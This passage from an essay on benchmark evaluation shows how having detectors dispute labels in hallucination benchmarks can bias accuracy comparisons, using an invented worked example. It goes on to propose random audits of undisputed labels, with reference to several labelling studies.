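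An invented example shows the size of the bias. A benchmark has 1,000 responses, 70 of them mislabelled. Detectors A and B are both 90% accurate. A is wrong about 14 of the 70 mislabelled responses, twice as many as expected by chance, while B's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors. People then review the 142 responses on which A disputes the label.

| Labels used | Measured accuracy of A | Measured accuracy of B |
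|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.8% | 84.4% |
| After a perfect review of A's disputes | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| If reviewers also accept a tenth of A's wrong objections | 92.3% | 88.2% |

The review corrects 56 wrong labels and brings B's score much closer to its true accuracy. But A now scores above its true accuracy, because it makes the same mistake on all 14 labels that are still wrong. The false gap between the detectors grows from 1.4 points to 2.5, and to about 4 if the reviewers sometimes defer to A.

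Leaving A out of the ranking, as Seo and colleagues did with their four models, removes the most obvious advantage, but it doesn't help if a detector from the same company, or one trained on A's output, stays in. Using several models to raise disputes is more effective, since a wrong label is then missed only if none of them disputes it. Seo and colleagues weakened this protection by screening the disputes, so people saw fewer than half of the roughly 700 labels that at least one model had disputed.

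### Auditing the undisputed labels

A random sample of the undisputed labels would show how many errors the models had missed. If the share of wrong labels in the sample is *r*, the estimated accuracy of the model that raised the disputes is

(share undisputed) × (1 − *r*) + (share disputed) × (share of disputes it won)

In the example, A and the labels agree on 858 responses, of which 14, or 1.6%, are mislabelled. A was right in 56 of the 142 disputes. The formula gives 0.858 × 0.984 + 0.142 × 0.394, or 90%, which is A's true accuracy. For other detectors, researchers would also need to compare each detector's verdicts with the audited labels, because detectors can differ in which hidden mistakes they share with the labels.

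Yu and colleagues audited 70 randomly chosen responses on which the model had agreed with the original annotation. They found more than 98% of the annotations accurate, which means at most one error. One error in 70 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 7.7%, or about 87 wrong annotations among the 1,129 responses that nobody else reviewed. Seo and colleagues did not review the labels that passed their screening, although early tests had suggested that few were bad. Nahum and colleagues, and Atasoy and colleagues, kept every undisputed label.

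An audit would be more useful if the reviewers didn't know which labels were in dispute. Researchers could mix disputed and undisputed responses and hide both the labels and the models' explanations. The undisputed responses would also serve as a control. If reviewers overturned 10% of the labels that no model had questioned, the models might have missed labeling errors, or the reviewers might have applied a stricter standard than the original annotators did. Written reasons would help to tell the two apart. This check matters most for the QAGS and SummEval review, in which the adjudicators used their own definitions of hallucination.

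Annotators of ClearFacts needed about four minutes per statement, so reviewing 200 more would take each annotator only about 13 hours. If they found four wrong labels among those 200, the best estimate would be 28 more among the 1,405 statements that people had not reviewed, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 71. Seo and colleagues found 117 wrong labels with the help of four models.
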